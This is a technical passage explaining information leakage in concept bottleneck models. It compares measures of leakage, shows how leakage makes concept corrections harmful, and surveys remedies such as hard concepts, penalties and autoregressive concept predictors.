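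Hard models also test the measures, since they should score zero. CTL and ICL were close to zero for them on every dataset. The oracle score was about as high for hard models as for the leaky models in the matched pairs. This is probably in part because its formula squares the differences, so random errors in the small networks add up instead of cancelling. The niche score was also high for hard models, and in the matched pairs it tended to be lower for the leakier model.

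An advantage of CTL and ICL is that they can be calculated separately for each concept. One concept leaked about equally in both dSprites models, while the leakage of others differed a lot. A user could treat a high score as a warning that correcting that concept is risky.

### Measures that use all the concepts at once

CTL examines one concept at a time. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use the whole list of concepts instead. They define leakage as

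I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y|c) − H(y|ĉ, c),

the information that the full list of predicted concepts ĉ adds about the label once the full list of true concepts c is known. To estimate it, they train one classifier to predict the label from c and another to predict it from c and ĉ together. The difference between their average log losses is the estimate.

Makonnen and colleagues tested the measure on artificial data in which they controlled how much extra information entered the concept values. In nearly all settings, the estimates fell as the leakage fell, most reliably when the classifiers were gradient-boosted decision trees. A few estimates were negative, though the true quantity cannot be. Makonnen and colleagues attribute this to noise and the limits of the estimator.

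A larger limitation of the definition is that the measure is zero for every model with a complete concept set, including one whose concept predictor has distorted its outputs to help a label predictor that is too simple. The model computes ĉ from the input x, so I(y; ĉ | c) can never exceed I(y; x | c), which is zero by definition when the concept set is complete. In the 3dshapes pair, the true concepts fully determine the label, so both models would score zero, even though corrections badly degrade one of them.

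The accuracy surplus has the same problem. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as the amount by which a model's label accuracy exceeds the best accuracy possible with true concepts:

Λ = max(accuracy of the model − best accuracy from true concepts, 0).

This measure is easy to interpret because any clear surplus over the accuracy that true concepts allow must, in an ordinary bottleneck model, come from extra information. Kalampalikis and colleagues make an exception for models with a side channel, which can legitimately exceed that limit. But no surplus is possible where true concepts already allow 100% accuracy, as in all three matched pairs. A model with an incomplete concept set can also leak without showing a surplus, if errors in its concepts lower accuracy as much as leakage raises it.

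Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, get around the complete-set problem by withholding concepts. Their accuracy-gap test goes like this:

1. Sort the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first.
2. Take the first ℓ concepts. Train one linear classifier to predict the label from their true values, and another to predict it from the model's values.
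3. Subtract the first classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms, from the second's. Count negative gaps as zero.
4. Repeat for every ℓ from 1 to k, average the gaps, and rescale so that the maximum is 1.

A few concepts weakly related to the label should predict it poorly. If the model's values for those concepts predict it well, they must contain extra information about the label. The test works even if the full concept set is complete, because the early rounds use only part of it. But both classifiers are linear, so the test can underestimate leakage that only a more flexible label predictor could use.

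### A code spread over two concepts

CTL and ICL can both be zero while the concept values reveal the label completely. Suppose "striped" and "long tail" are each present in half the photographs, independently of each other and of whether the animal is a cat or a dog. A concept predictor always gets both right, but with two levels of confidence. High confidence is 0.99 for a concept that is present and 0.01 for one that is absent, and lower confidence is 0.97 or 0.03. The levels match for cats and differ for dogs, as in this made-up example:

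| Confidence in "striped" | Confidence in "long tail" | Share of photographs | Animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | 25% | cat |
| high | lower | 25% | dog |
| lower | high | 25% | dog |
| lower | lower | 25% | cat |

Half the photographs with high confidence in "striped" show cats, and so do half of those with lower confidence. The value for "striped" alone therefore gives no information about the animal. The same is true of "long tail", so CTL is zero. The two values are also independent of each other, so ICL is zero. Together, however, they always identify the animal, because it is a dog when exactly one of the two confidences is high (an exclusive-or pattern).

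The table below compares this code with the 3dshapes pair. The 3dshapes entries in the first two rows are measurements, and all other entries follow from the definitions.

| Measure | 3dshapes pair | Exclusive-or code |
|---|---|---|
| CTL and ICL | higher for the leaky model | 0 |
| Oracle impurity | too variable to tell | 0 |
| Conditional information, I(y; ĉ \| c) | 0 for both models | 1 bit, the maximum |
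| Accuracy surplus | 0 for both models | up to 50 percentage points |
| Accuracy gap | probably higher for the leaky model | small at best |

None of these measures handles both cases well, so a sensible check would combine CTL with the conditional information. It's unclear how often the exclusive-or case matters in practice. Pure exclusive-or codes are probably rare, because training improves a model in small steps. A code that uses a single concept's confidence helps from the first step, but in an exclusive-or code neither confidence is useful without the other. Partial exclusive-or codes would still make CTL underestimate leakage.

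### Low scores for a model that ignores its concepts

CTL and ICL measure what the concept values contain, which matters only if the label predictor uses those values. *Measuring What Matters* includes a model for which it does not. The benchmark consists of small images of fictional robots of two types, with body parts as concepts and a known rule that links them to the type. The researchers calculated both scores for four designs, using one training run each:

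| Design | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept vectors | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic concept vectors | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based | 0.002 | 0.000 |

An energy-based model learns how well an image, a list of concepts and a label fit together. The version in the benchmark predicts the label from the image and switches to the concept values only when someone intervenes. The concepts play no part in the original prediction, so they are unlikely to carry extra information. Choosing the design with the lowest leakage scores would therefore mean choosing the one whose displayed concepts explain its predictions the least.

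The standard model shows the opposite error. It has a CTL of 0.052, but rounding its concept predictions to 0 or 1 left its accuracy unchanged. Its probabilities carried some extra information, but the label predictor evidently did not depend on it.

### Corrections that make predictions worse

The best-documented harm of leakage is that models lose accuracy after correct interventions. In the robot benchmark, the researchers entered true concept values and, as a control, re-entered each model's own answers, rounded to present or absent. Re-entering a model's own answers doesn't correct anything, so any loss of accuracy must come from replacing the original number.

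The researchers did this for a standard bottleneck model on two carefully chosen concept sets, and for a "label-free" model on three automated ones. A label-free model needs no human concept annotations because it learns its concepts from CLIP, a network that rates how well an image matches a phrase. The changes in accuracy below are in percentage points, for the robots on which they intervened.

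| Source of the concepts | Own answers re-entered | True values entered |
|---|---|---|
| The labelling rule itself | 0.0 | +25.4 |
| A list that annotators might make | 0.0 | +27.7 |
| The same list, labelled by CLIP | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| A list written by a language model | −7.8 | −7.8 |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | −5.2 | −5.2 |

On the last two sets, intervening with the true values did exactly as much damage as intervening with the model's own answers. With CLIP's labels, correcting every concept lowered overall accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%, barely better than the 50% expected from random guessing. The researchers conclude that the label-free models relied on information in the exact scores, which any intervention destroys.

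That is the most likely explanation, but the control can't fully rule out an effect of unfamiliar inputs. An intervention on a label-free model sets the score to the 5th or 95th percentile of its training values, and the label predictor may not have been trained on several such extremes at once. The rows also differ in both the source of the concepts and the design of the model. Even with the labelling rule's concepts, the model with concept vectors lost 16.4 points when given its own answers, although true values still gave it a net gain of 18.0.

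Two real datasets show a similar pattern. One of them, Derm7pt, contains close-up photographs of skin lesions, with seven concepts annotated by clinicians. A model trained on the clinicians' concepts improved from 69.0% to 83.8% when the researchers corrected every concept. With a label-free model, a doctor who fixed only the most obvious mistake would have made the results worse. That model started at 69.7%, dropped to 62.4% after at most one correction per image and to 60.0% after two, and rose to 68.8% once every concept had its true value.

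The other test used 25 species from the bird dataset, with the raw crowdworker annotations. Correcting all concepts raised the accuracy of a model trained on those annotations from 39.6% to 70.6%, but lowered a label-free model's accuracy from 84.8% to 44.5%. These figures come from a single training run. Crowdworkers' mistakes may account for part of the drop but are unlikely to explain all of it, because the other model reached 70.6% on annotations of the same quality. Up to ten corrections lowered the label-free model's accuracy by only 1.5 points, so the large drop came from replacing concepts in bulk, which few users would do.

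### Concepts read from the wrong place

The prediction for a concept such as "leg colour" should depend on the legs. Espinosa Zarlenga cites Raman and colleagues (2025) as evidence that soft concept representations may not have this kind of locality. If changing the background can alter the predicted leg colour, a prediction of "yellow legs" may partly reflect the background, and so gives the user less information about the bird than it appears to.

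It's doubtful whether poor locality counts as harm from leakage. Parisini and colleagues list it as a problem that can arise when the concept predictor is badly suited to the data. The misplaced saliency maps of Margeloiu and colleagues also suggest a cause other than leakage, since independent models produced them too. Poor locality and leakage both make the concept names misleading, but fixing one doesn't necessarily fix the other.

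### Inputs unlike the training data

Leaked information may also stop working when the inputs change. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) studies interventions on such inputs. Espinosa Zarlenga's later paper cites it for the claim that leakage can severely affect intervenability under distribution shift.

This could happen with concept vectors, for example, because both of a concept's vectors come from the image, and a correction only changes which one the label predictor receives. Any leaked information in the chosen vector remains after the correction. If the image is unlike those in training, that information may be wrong or unreadable, and the user has no way to remove it.

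In the robot benchmark, a robot's type depends partly on whether its feet are pointed or flat, but one concept set lists only six specific foot shapes. In the test images, 40% of robots have feet of four other shapes, so all six foot concepts are absent and don't indicate whether the feet are pointed. The model with concept vectors still leaked this unreadable information, since a probe trained on the vectors of these unfamiliar robots could tell pointed feet from flat ones at least 99% of the time.

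The label predictor, trained only on familiar robots, made little use of this. A probe also trained only on familiar robots was right between 30% and 90% of the time on unfamiliar ones across four training runs. Before any intervention, the model's label accuracy was 90–91% on familiar robots and 71–83% on unfamiliar ones.

For comparison, the standard bottleneck model classified 77% of the unfamiliar robots correctly after the researchers corrected every concept. The leaked information was therefore not clearly worse than none. The danger is that accuracy on familiar data gives a false impression of how well the model performs without the missing concept.

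### What people do with the concepts

These experiments all simulate the user, and real users are less thorough. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, reported two experiments with 705 participants. They trained the two stages of their models independently and neither varied nor measured leakage, so the results show what users could lose when concepts are misleading, but not that leakage causes the loss.

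In one experiment, participants judged whether emails were fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". In the other, participants told apart two species of sparrow, using concepts such as a striped chest. Each person classified ten items, and the model was right about eight. Bogani and colleagues chose sparrow photographs in which all six concepts were visible and checked the annotations by hand, to avoid the species-level errors in the bird dataset.

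| Help from the model | Emails classified correctly | Sparrows classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Seeing the concepts helped compared with having no model, but the gain over seeing only the label was small and not statistically significant in either experiment.

Seeing the concepts did help people catch some of the model's mistakes. When the model misclassified an email, participants who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its label. Leakage could reduce this benefit, because the label can then depend on information that none of the displayed concepts describes.

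About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. The rest edited infrequently, but mostly where a concept was wrong. Participants changed 33% of the incorrect sparrow concepts and 5% of the correct ones. For emails, they changed 22% and 9%. Simulated users in the model experiments usually fix every concept they are asked about, so the results of those experiments are closer to a best case than to normal use.

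Editing was associated with higher accuracy only for the sparrows, where participants were right on 88% of items with at least one edit and 79% of the others. When people who never edited were excluded, the group that could edit reached 86% accuracy, significantly above the 79% of the group that saw only the label. More motivated participants may have been more likely to edit, which would exaggerate the benefit, but Bogani and colleagues point out that the same exclusion made no difference for emails.

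Overall trust in the model did not differ significantly between the groups. But in both experiments, people who had edited concepts gave the model lower ratings than the label-only group did on whether it could do the task better than a novice, one of eight questions. Bogani and colleagues suggest that seeing concept errors may have undermined the editors' confidence. Leakage wouldn't necessarily give users that warning, since a leaky model can display every concept correctly.

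## Why do hard concepts block leakage, and why do they cost accuracy?

A hard model differs from an ordinary soft one in both training and prediction. Its label predictor trains on the annotated concepts. At prediction time, the label predictor receives sampled lists of zeros and ones, and the model averages its answers over these samples. Havasi and colleagues train the concept predictor and label predictor independently, so neither training objective includes the other predictor's output.

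### What training on true concepts prevents

In the earlier cat and dog example, the concept predictor gave "fur" and "tail" the values (0.99, 0.97) for cats and (0.97, 0.99) for dogs, so a label predictor trained on these values could tell the animals apart. In a hard model, the label predictor receives (1, 1) for every training photograph. Because half of those photographs show cats, the best it can learn is a probability of 0.5 for each animal. The concept predictor may still output slightly different values for cats and dogs, but the label predictor never trains on them.

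The tilt still has a small effect, because the probabilities determine how often each list comes up. "Fur but no tail" appears in 2.97% of the draws for a cat and 0.97% of those for a dog, and these figures are reversed for "tail but no fur". This difference can change the averaged label probability by at most two percentage points, whereas a soft label predictor can turn the same tilt into a near-certain prediction. Two points could still decide a tie, but which label won would depend on how the label predictor treats animals with fur and no tail, since it has learned no code for cats and dogs.

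Independently trained soft models train on true concepts but pass probabilities instead of zeros and ones, which helps separate the effect of training from the effect of passing hard values. When Havasi and colleagues corrected concepts, both these models and the hard ones improved, while sequential and joint models quickly got worse. Training on true concepts therefore seems to be enough for interventions to help.

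A smaller benefit of passing zeros and ones to the label predictor can be slightly higher label accuracy. On the early warning score, independently trained soft models and hard models both had 38.7% joint concept accuracy, but label accuracy was 45.9% for the soft models and 46.6% for the hard ones. A likely reason is that the soft models' label predictor was trained only on zeros and ones, not on values such as 0.6 that it receives at test time.

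The gap on the bird task was larger, at 72.8% against 79.5%, but it's harder to interpret because the hard model trained for 150 epochs instead of 60 and had a two-layer label predictor instead of a linear one. Its joint concept accuracy was also higher, at 68% against 48%. Leakage can't explain the difference in concept accuracy, because both concept predictors train only on concepts.

### Can zeros and ones still leak?

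Rounding protects less against leakage if the label predictor trains on predicted concepts, because wrong predictions can still carry information beyond the true concepts. If every rounded prediction is correct, the predictions equal the true concepts and can't carry any extra information.

Suppose the concept predictor misses the tail in 20% of cat photographs, because cats often sit on their tails, and in 2% of dog photographs. A label predictor trained on these predictions can learn that "no tail" means a cat. It will be right 59% of the time, even though every animal has a tail and the true concept would allow only 50%. Joint training could make this worse by increasing whichever concept errors help predict the label. But this leakage consists of wrong concept predictions, so it lowers concept accuracy, whereas soft predictions can leak information without lowering it.

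Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) raise a broader objection in *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, arguing that hard models also leak through irrelevant concepts. They cite the random-plane experiment of Mahinpei and colleagues, in which a model distinguished odd digits from even ones with 55.8% accuracy using one meaningless binary concept and 78.3% using 100. When probabilities replaced the binary values, accuracy was 59.2% with one concept and 92.4% with 100.

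The evidence of leakage is the accuracy gap between soft and binary values, which grew from 3.4 points with one concept to 14.1 with 100. The accuracy of the binary concepts is not itself evidence of leakage, because a random plane's true value carries some information about a digit's shape. Mahinpei and colleagues also appear to have trained the binary comparison on the concepts' actual values, not on predictions. Meaningless concepts would make poor explanations even with a perfect concept predictor, so that problem calls for a better list of concepts.

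Hard concepts therefore block leakage under independent training, but only partly under sequential or joint training. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) trained hard bird models jointly and independently. The oracle impurity score, where lower is better, was 4.31 for joint training and 3.77 for independent training. Independent training was expected to score lower, but the gap was about as large as the variation between runs, and Parisini and colleagues had found this score unreliable for hard models.

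Noisy annotations create an exception even in independent training. Suppose one species has black wings and another brown, and annotators record the wrong colour at random for 20% of photographs. The recorded colour then identifies the species 80% of the time. A concept predictor trained on these annotations can learn which colour is more likely for each bird, and its rounded predictions can be right every time. The hard model then identifies every species correctly. Its predicted concept holds more information about the label than the annotated one, which counts as leakage under the formal definition. But the extra information comes from correcting errors in the recorded wing colour, so the model's explanation is still sound.

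### Missing concepts

A hard model loses accuracy if the concept set is incomplete. In the earlier example with four equally likely animals, "two-legged" leaves two candidates, so a hard model with only that concept is right at most half the time. A soft model can do better by leaking the bit that distinguishes the two candidates.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) shows how large the difference between soft and hard concepts can be. It compares a standard soft model with a hard one that has an autoregressive concept predictor, using several datasets from which concepts were deliberately left out.

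| Task | Soft model | Hard model |
|---|---|---|
| Object shape (MPI3D) | 99.9% | 24.2% |
| Object shape (Shapes3D) | 100.0% | 29.7% |
| Everyday photographs (CIFAR-10) | 73.8% | 68.9% |
| Bird species, 12 of 27 concept groups | 77.6% | 75.5% |

In the two shape tasks, the remaining concepts carry little information about the label, so nearly all of the soft model's accuracy must come from leakage. Accuracy drops much less on the photographs, where the remaining concepts are more informative.

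Almudévar and colleagues also examined the numbers each model's concept predictor produces, before the hard model converts them to zeros and ones. They measured how much these numbers reduce uncertainty about omitted properties, beyond what the true concepts already do. On MPI3D, the reduction was 28.2% for the hard model and 28.1% for the soft one. The hard model's predictor therefore produces about as much extra information as the soft model's, and the hard model blocks it only when it converts the numbers to zeros and ones. If users also see the underlying probabilities, those may still contain the extra information.

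Havasi and colleagues deal with missing concepts by adding a side channel, a separate path for information that the named concepts do not hold.

### Impossible combinations

A hard model can lose accuracy even with a complete concept set, because the usual concept predictor treats concepts as independent given the input. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists this assumption, alongside leakage, as one of the field's five main limitations.

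Havasi and colleagues give the example of fur and scales, which exclude each other. Suppose every animal in the training data has one or the other, and a dim photograph could equally well show a ferret or a snake. The correct probability is 0.5 for each concept. An independent predictor multiplies these probabilities to get the probability of each combination:

| Fur | Scales | Correct probability | Independent prediction |
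|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| no | yes | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| yes | yes | 0 | 0.25 |
| no | no | 0 | 0.25 |

Half of the draws describe an animal that doesn't exist in the data. The label predictor was never trained on these combinations of concepts, so its training doesn't determine what it predicts for them.

To see the effect on a prediction, suppose the label is "eats meat", which is true of both ferrets and snakes. Averaging over the two possible combinations gives a probability of 1. The independent predictor gives

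0.25 · 1 + 0.25 · 1 + 0.25a + 0.25b,

where a and b are the label predictor's answers for the two impossible combinations. The result can be anywhere from 0.5 to 1, although the photograph leaves no doubt about the label.

Better training of the individual concepts can't fix this, because 0.5 is already the correct probability for each one. Even the best independent predictor has a concept loss that exceeds the lowest possible loss by

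Σ H(c_k|x) − H(c|x),

averaged over inputs, which is the sum of the uncertainties about the separate concepts minus the uncertainty about the whole list. For this photograph, the difference is 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

A soft model passes the pair (0.5, 0.5) to its label predictor, which can learn that the pair means "one or the other" if it trains on predicted concepts. A hard model's label predictor receives each draw separately, so it can't learn this.

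The problem grows with the number of related concepts. After the majority vote in the bird dataset, every species has a fixed list of concepts. If an image could equally be either of two species that differ in ten concepts, the network gives each of those ten a probability of 0.5. Only two of the 1,024 equally likely combinations match either species, and the other 99.8% are mixtures. The label predictor may still be fairly accurate, since a mixture agrees with both species on about 100 other concepts and may resemble few other birds.

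Impossible draws can also look normal. Suppose a blood pressure reading in the early warning task lies midway between moderate and severe hypotension, and a patient can have only one of the two. A quarter of independent draws will contain neither concept. The label predictor was trained on many patients with normal blood pressure, who also have neither concept, so it confidently adds 0 to the score instead of 2 or 3.

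Havasi and colleagues report that the concept sets were complete in both of their main comparisons, so missing concepts shouldn't explain the accuracy gaps there. On the warning score, the hard model reached 46.6% accuracy, compared with 48.0% for the best joint soft model. On the birds, the hard model reached 79.5% and the soft model 82.7%. Their remedy is an autoregressive concept predictor, which uses the earlier concepts to predict the next one.

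A simpler fix is available if the designer knows in advance which concepts exclude each other. In *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024) give each such group a set of probabilities that add up to 1 and select the most likely member. This rules out impossible combinations within a group but doesn't capture looser relationships between groups, such as between a bird's wing colour and its beak shape.

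### Averaging rounded predictions

Hard concepts also discard useful uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues used Monte Carlo dropout to try to keep this uncertainty without leakage. Dropout switches off random units of a network during training, and Monte Carlo dropout also does this at prediction time, so repeated runs on the same input give slightly different answers. Lockhart and colleagues round the concept predictions in each run and then average the rounded values.

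If an input lies far from the boundary between "present" and "absent", every run gives the same rounded answer, so the average is exactly 0 or 1 and doesn't show how far away the input is. That distance is what leaks in sequential training. Near the boundary, the runs disagree, and the average might be 0.6.

They tested this on the earlier points on a plane, whose true concept is useless for predicting the label, and on two ambiguous versions:

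| Type of data | Probabilities | Rounded once | Average of rounded runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept is clear for every point | 85.6% | 49.5% | 49.7% |
| Concept is slightly ambiguous for one label | 99.5% | 48.6% | 59.5% |
| Concept is highly ambiguous for one label | 99.7% | 51.9% | 95.2% |

The order of the two steps matters. When they averaged the probabilities without rounding, accuracy on the clear data was still 83.7%.

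Lockhart and colleagues regard the 95.2% as a legitimate use of uncertainty, but it meets the formal definition of leakage because the averaged value predicts the label far better than the true concept does. A user who resolved the ambiguity and entered the true value would remove information the label predictor relied on. The method therefore blocks leakage from clear concepts but not from ambiguous ones. On the handwritten digits, the method performed about the same as ordinary rounding.

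### Confining leakage to marked branches

Ragkousis and Parbhoo allow some leakage but make it visible. Their label predictor is a decision tree, which sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions until they reach an end point called a leaf. The method goes like this:

1. Fit a tree to the true concepts, with a minimum number of training examples per leaf.
2. Take the examples in one leaf. For the concepts that the tree used to get there, replace the true values with predicted probabilities, adjusted so that predictions of 0.7 are right about 70% of the time. Keep the true values of the other concepts.
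3. Try to split the leaf again with the same minimum size. The true concepts could not split it further, so a new split should come from extra information in the probabilities.
4. Attach any new branches to the original tree and mark them as leaky.

A split's leakage is how much it reduces uncertainty about the label, in bits. This estimates the same conditional information that Makonnen and colleagues later measured with pairs of classifiers, but it also shows where in the tree the leakage occurs. However, the tree picks the best of many possible thresholds, so some of the measured reduction could be due to chance, especially in small leaves.

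In one example, the annotated concepts could not separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers. The extended tree separated them by splitting on whether the probability of a solid breast pattern was below 70%. A user can accept this extra split or stop at the original leaf and take its most common label.

On a set of handwritten sixes, eights and nines, with length, thickness and width as concepts, the method extended three of 15 leaves. The largest gain was 0.23 bits, in a leaf whose accuracy rose from 44.9% to 57.7%. With a jointly trained concept predictor, the method extended six leaves, and the same leaf gained 0.97 bits and reached 80.7% accuracy.

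Confining leakage in this way recovers little of the lost accuracy. On the bird data, with only 45 concepts, a hard tree scored 46.5% and the extended tree 47.4%, while a tree that could use probabilities everywhere scored 55.6%.

### Fixing which concepts count for each class

Sun and colleagues remove the trained label predictor altogether. They ask GPT-4 for five visible parts of each class, such as a bird's beak, and six descriptions of each part. A fixed table M records which of these concepts belong to which class. The score for class j is

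Σ c_i · M_ij,

the sum of the predicted probabilities of its concepts. During training, they mark each image only with concepts that belong to its correct class, choosing the two descriptions of each part that best match the image according to CLIP. The training loss penalises both wrong concepts and wrong labels.

This stops the model from encoding "cat" or "dog" in the values of "fur" and "tail". If those are the only concepts for both animals, both scores are the same sum, so changing the values can't separate them. Sun and colleagues generalise that only concepts belonging to just one of two classes can decide between them, and conclude that the method eliminates leakage from probabilities.

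Nothing limits what the probability of a distinguishing concept can encode, so that conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose "retractable claws" belongs only to cats. The concept predictor can then lower the label loss by raising that probability whenever it recognises a cat, even if the paws are out of view. The training annotations also depend on the class, so a network can predict them well by recognising the class first and then predicting that class's concepts.

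Accuracy on the birds is 86.0%, close to the 86.4% of a classifier that used the network's features directly. To test for leakage, Sun and colleagues removed the most important concepts and found that accuracy fell faster than in rival models, which they interpret as a sign of low leakage. But each class score depends on a small fixed set of concepts, so removing them would quickly lower accuracy whether or not they leaked.

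### Penalising extra information

Another approach adds a penalty to the training loss for information that the concept values should not hold. Almudévar and colleagues penalise I(Z_j; X | C_j), the information about the input X that remains in the model's value Z_j for a concept once the concept's true value C_j is known. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty grows with the squared distance between the value and a fixed target, 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. They also add random noise to each value, which makes small differences harder to use.

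A weight γ sets the strength of the penalty. The "extra information" columns below use the measure described earlier, the reduction in uncertainty about omitted properties relevant to the task.

| Penalty | MPI3D extra information | MPI3D accuracy | Shapes3D extra information | Shapes3D accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 99.9% | 18.1% | 100.0% |
| Low γ | 10.7% | 92.7% | 2.5% | 100.0% |
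| Medium γ | 6.7% | 46.0% | 0.2% | 32.2% |
| High γ | 0.0% | 24.9% | 0.0% | 30.1% |

With a high γ, accuracy falls to roughly the level of the hard models, as expected if the penalty removes the leaked information. With a low γ, the Shapes3D model appears almost free of extra information but still predicts every label correctly, even though the concepts alone allow only about 30% accuracy. The measure tracks omitted properties such as floor colour, so it can miss information that encodes the label directly.

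The penalty was less effective on photographs. On CIFAR-10, a high γ reduced the extra information only from 18.5% to 17.6%, while accuracy fell from 73.8% to 70.5%. Almudévar and colleagues nevertheless report that models with a low or medium γ responded best to interventions on CIFAR-10 and the birds, especially when the user corrected only some of the concepts.

Galliamov and colleagues penalise a different quantity. They maximise

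I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) − β · I(X; C),

where Z is the network's internal representation, C the predicted concepts, Y the label and X the input. In their main experiments β is 0.5. On the birds, one version of the penalty raised a soft joint model's accuracy from 70.8% to 72.7% and lowered its oracle impurity from 4.69 to 2.01. For an independently trained hard model, accuracy rose from 64.4% to 68.9%, but impurity barely changed. Results on a dataset of animal photographs were mixed, with small gains for some models and small losses for others.

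It's doubtful that this objective discourages leakage of the label. One extra bit about the label in the concepts raises both I(C; Y) and I(X; C) by 1 bit, so with β = 0.5 the objective rises by at least half a bit. The penalty should mainly remove details of the input that are irrelevant to the label. The impurity score wouldn't show whether label leakage had fallen, because it tests for information about other concepts. Galliamov and colleagues also found that their standard bottleneck models kept more information about the input with the penalty than without it, so the improvements may have some other cause.

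Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, penalise label leakage directly when training a model that classifies news articles from a photograph and a short text. They make the concepts-task leakage score (CTL) from the previous section smooth so that training can minimise it. The penalty is the squared difference between how much information the predicted concepts and the true concepts hold about the label, so it also discourages predictions that hold too little.

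Moreau and colleagues also replace the linear label predictor with a more flexible one that learns a separate curve for each concept and class and adds the results. This addresses another cause of leakage, a label predictor too simple for the task. The new predictor keeps each concept's contribution visible, but it can't represent interactions between concepts. The researchers report much less leakage, accuracy matching that of models without a bottleneck, and the best overall balance with concept accuracy among the methods they compared.

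A low CTL is weaker evidence for this model than for others, because training minimised CTL directly. CTL would not detect a code spread over several concepts, such as the earlier exclusive-or example. The concept annotations are similarity scores from other neural networks, so they may already contain information beyond what the concept names suggest. The penalty does not count that information as leakage.

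## How does an autoregressive concept predictor work?

An autoregressive concept predictor predicts concepts in a fixed order, each from the input and the concepts before it. "Autoregressive" describes any model whose earlier outputs become inputs to its later steps, such as a language model that produces text one word at a time. If "fur" comes before "scales", the network for "scales" receives both the photograph and the prediction for "fur", so it can give scales a low probability if the animal has fur. Havasi and colleagues use this predictor in a hard model, in place of one that predicts each concept separately.

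### The chain rule

The probability of a whole list of concepts is a product with one factor per concept:

p(c|x) = Π_k p(c_k | x, c_1, …, c_{k−1})

This factorization is the chain rule of probability. It holds for every distribution, so it requires no assumptions about how the concepts relate to each other. An independent predictor leaves c_1 to c_{k−1} out of the factor for each c_k, which is correct only if the concepts are independent of each other given the input.

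Suppose a blurry photograph has a 0.6 probability of showing fur. The probability of scales is 0.05 if the animal has fur and 0.9 if it doesn't. These made-up numbers fix the probability of all four combinations:

| Fur | Scales | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.6 × 0.05 | 0.03 |
| yes | no | 0.6 × 0.95 | 0.57 |
| no | yes | 0.4 × 0.90 | 0.36 |
| no | no | 0.4 × 0.10 | 0.04 |

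The total probability of scales is 0.03 + 0.36 = 0.39. An independent predictor with the same probabilities of 0.6 for fur and 0.39 for scales would assign a probability of 0.23 to an animal having both, instead of 0.03.

The last of the 112 bird concepts depends on the 111 before it, which have 2¹¹¹ possible combinations of values, too many to list in a table with a probability for each. Havasi and colleagues instead approximate these probabilities with one small neural network per concept. On the bird task, Inception v3, a large image network, first processes the photograph. Each concept's network then takes Inception's output and the values of all earlier concepts, passes them through a hidden layer of 50 units, and outputs a probability.

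The version for the early warning score works the same way at a smaller scale. A shared layer turns the 13 input features into 100 numbers, and each concept's network has a hidden layer of 20 units. The network for the last of the 22 concepts therefore has 121 inputs, 100 from the shared layer and 21 from the earlier concepts.

### Classifier chains

The design comes from multi-label classification, which gives one item several yes-or-no tags, such as the moods of a song. Jesse Read and three colleagues introduced classifier chains for this task in 2009. They trained one classifier per tag, ordered the classifiers, and gave each one the outputs of those before it. In 2010, Dembczyński, Cheng and Hüllermeier published a probabilistic version, in which each classifier supplies one factor of the product above.

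A chain can improve accuracy on individual tags as well as on whole lists. *Classifier Chains* (Read, Pfahringer and colleagues, 2019) explains that later classifiers can use earlier tags as extra features. For example, a linear classifier with two yes-or-no inputs can't learn the tag "exactly one is present". But if it also receives the tag "at least one is present", it can double that tag and subtract both inputs, which gives 1 when exactly one is present and 0 otherwise.

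Read and colleagues add that powerful classifiers need this help less, because they can work out such patterns from the input alone. That probably applies to the bird model, whose small networks all receive the output of a large image network. If so, the chain helps there mainly by modeling which concepts occur together. *Multilabel Classification with R Package mlr* (2017), which describes a software library, points out that chaining can't help at all if the tags are independent.

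The original chains were greedy, meaning each classifier's more probable answer became final before the next classifier ran. This can miss the most probable list of tags. In a three-tag example from Read and colleagues, the greedy list has a probability of 0.268, while another list has 0.288. Checking every list would avoid the problem, but the number of lists doubles with each added tag.

### Training and prediction

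Training maximises the log-probability of the annotated concepts, which the chain rule turns into a sum:

log p(c|x) = Σ_k log p(c_k | x, c_1, …, c_{k−1})

During training, each network receives the true values of the earlier concepts from the annotations, so it doesn't need the other networks' predictions. For the bird model, Havasi and colleagues trained only the small networks for the first 50 passes through the data, leaving Inception unchanged, and then trained for another 150 passes. The label predictor learns separately from the true concepts.

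There are no annotations at prediction time, so the model has to generate the earlier concepts itself:

1. Compute the shared features from the input.
2. Compute the probability of the first concept and draw a 0 or 1 with that probability.
3. Give this value to the second concept's network, draw the second concept, and continue to the end of the list.
4. Pass the finished list to the label predictor and record its label probabilities.
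5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 200 lists, then average the label probabilities.

For the blurry photograph, about 120 of the 200 lists will include fur, and about six of those will also include scales. Of the remaining 80 or so, about 72 will include scales. The averaged label probability has a standard error from sampling of at most 3.5 percentage points.

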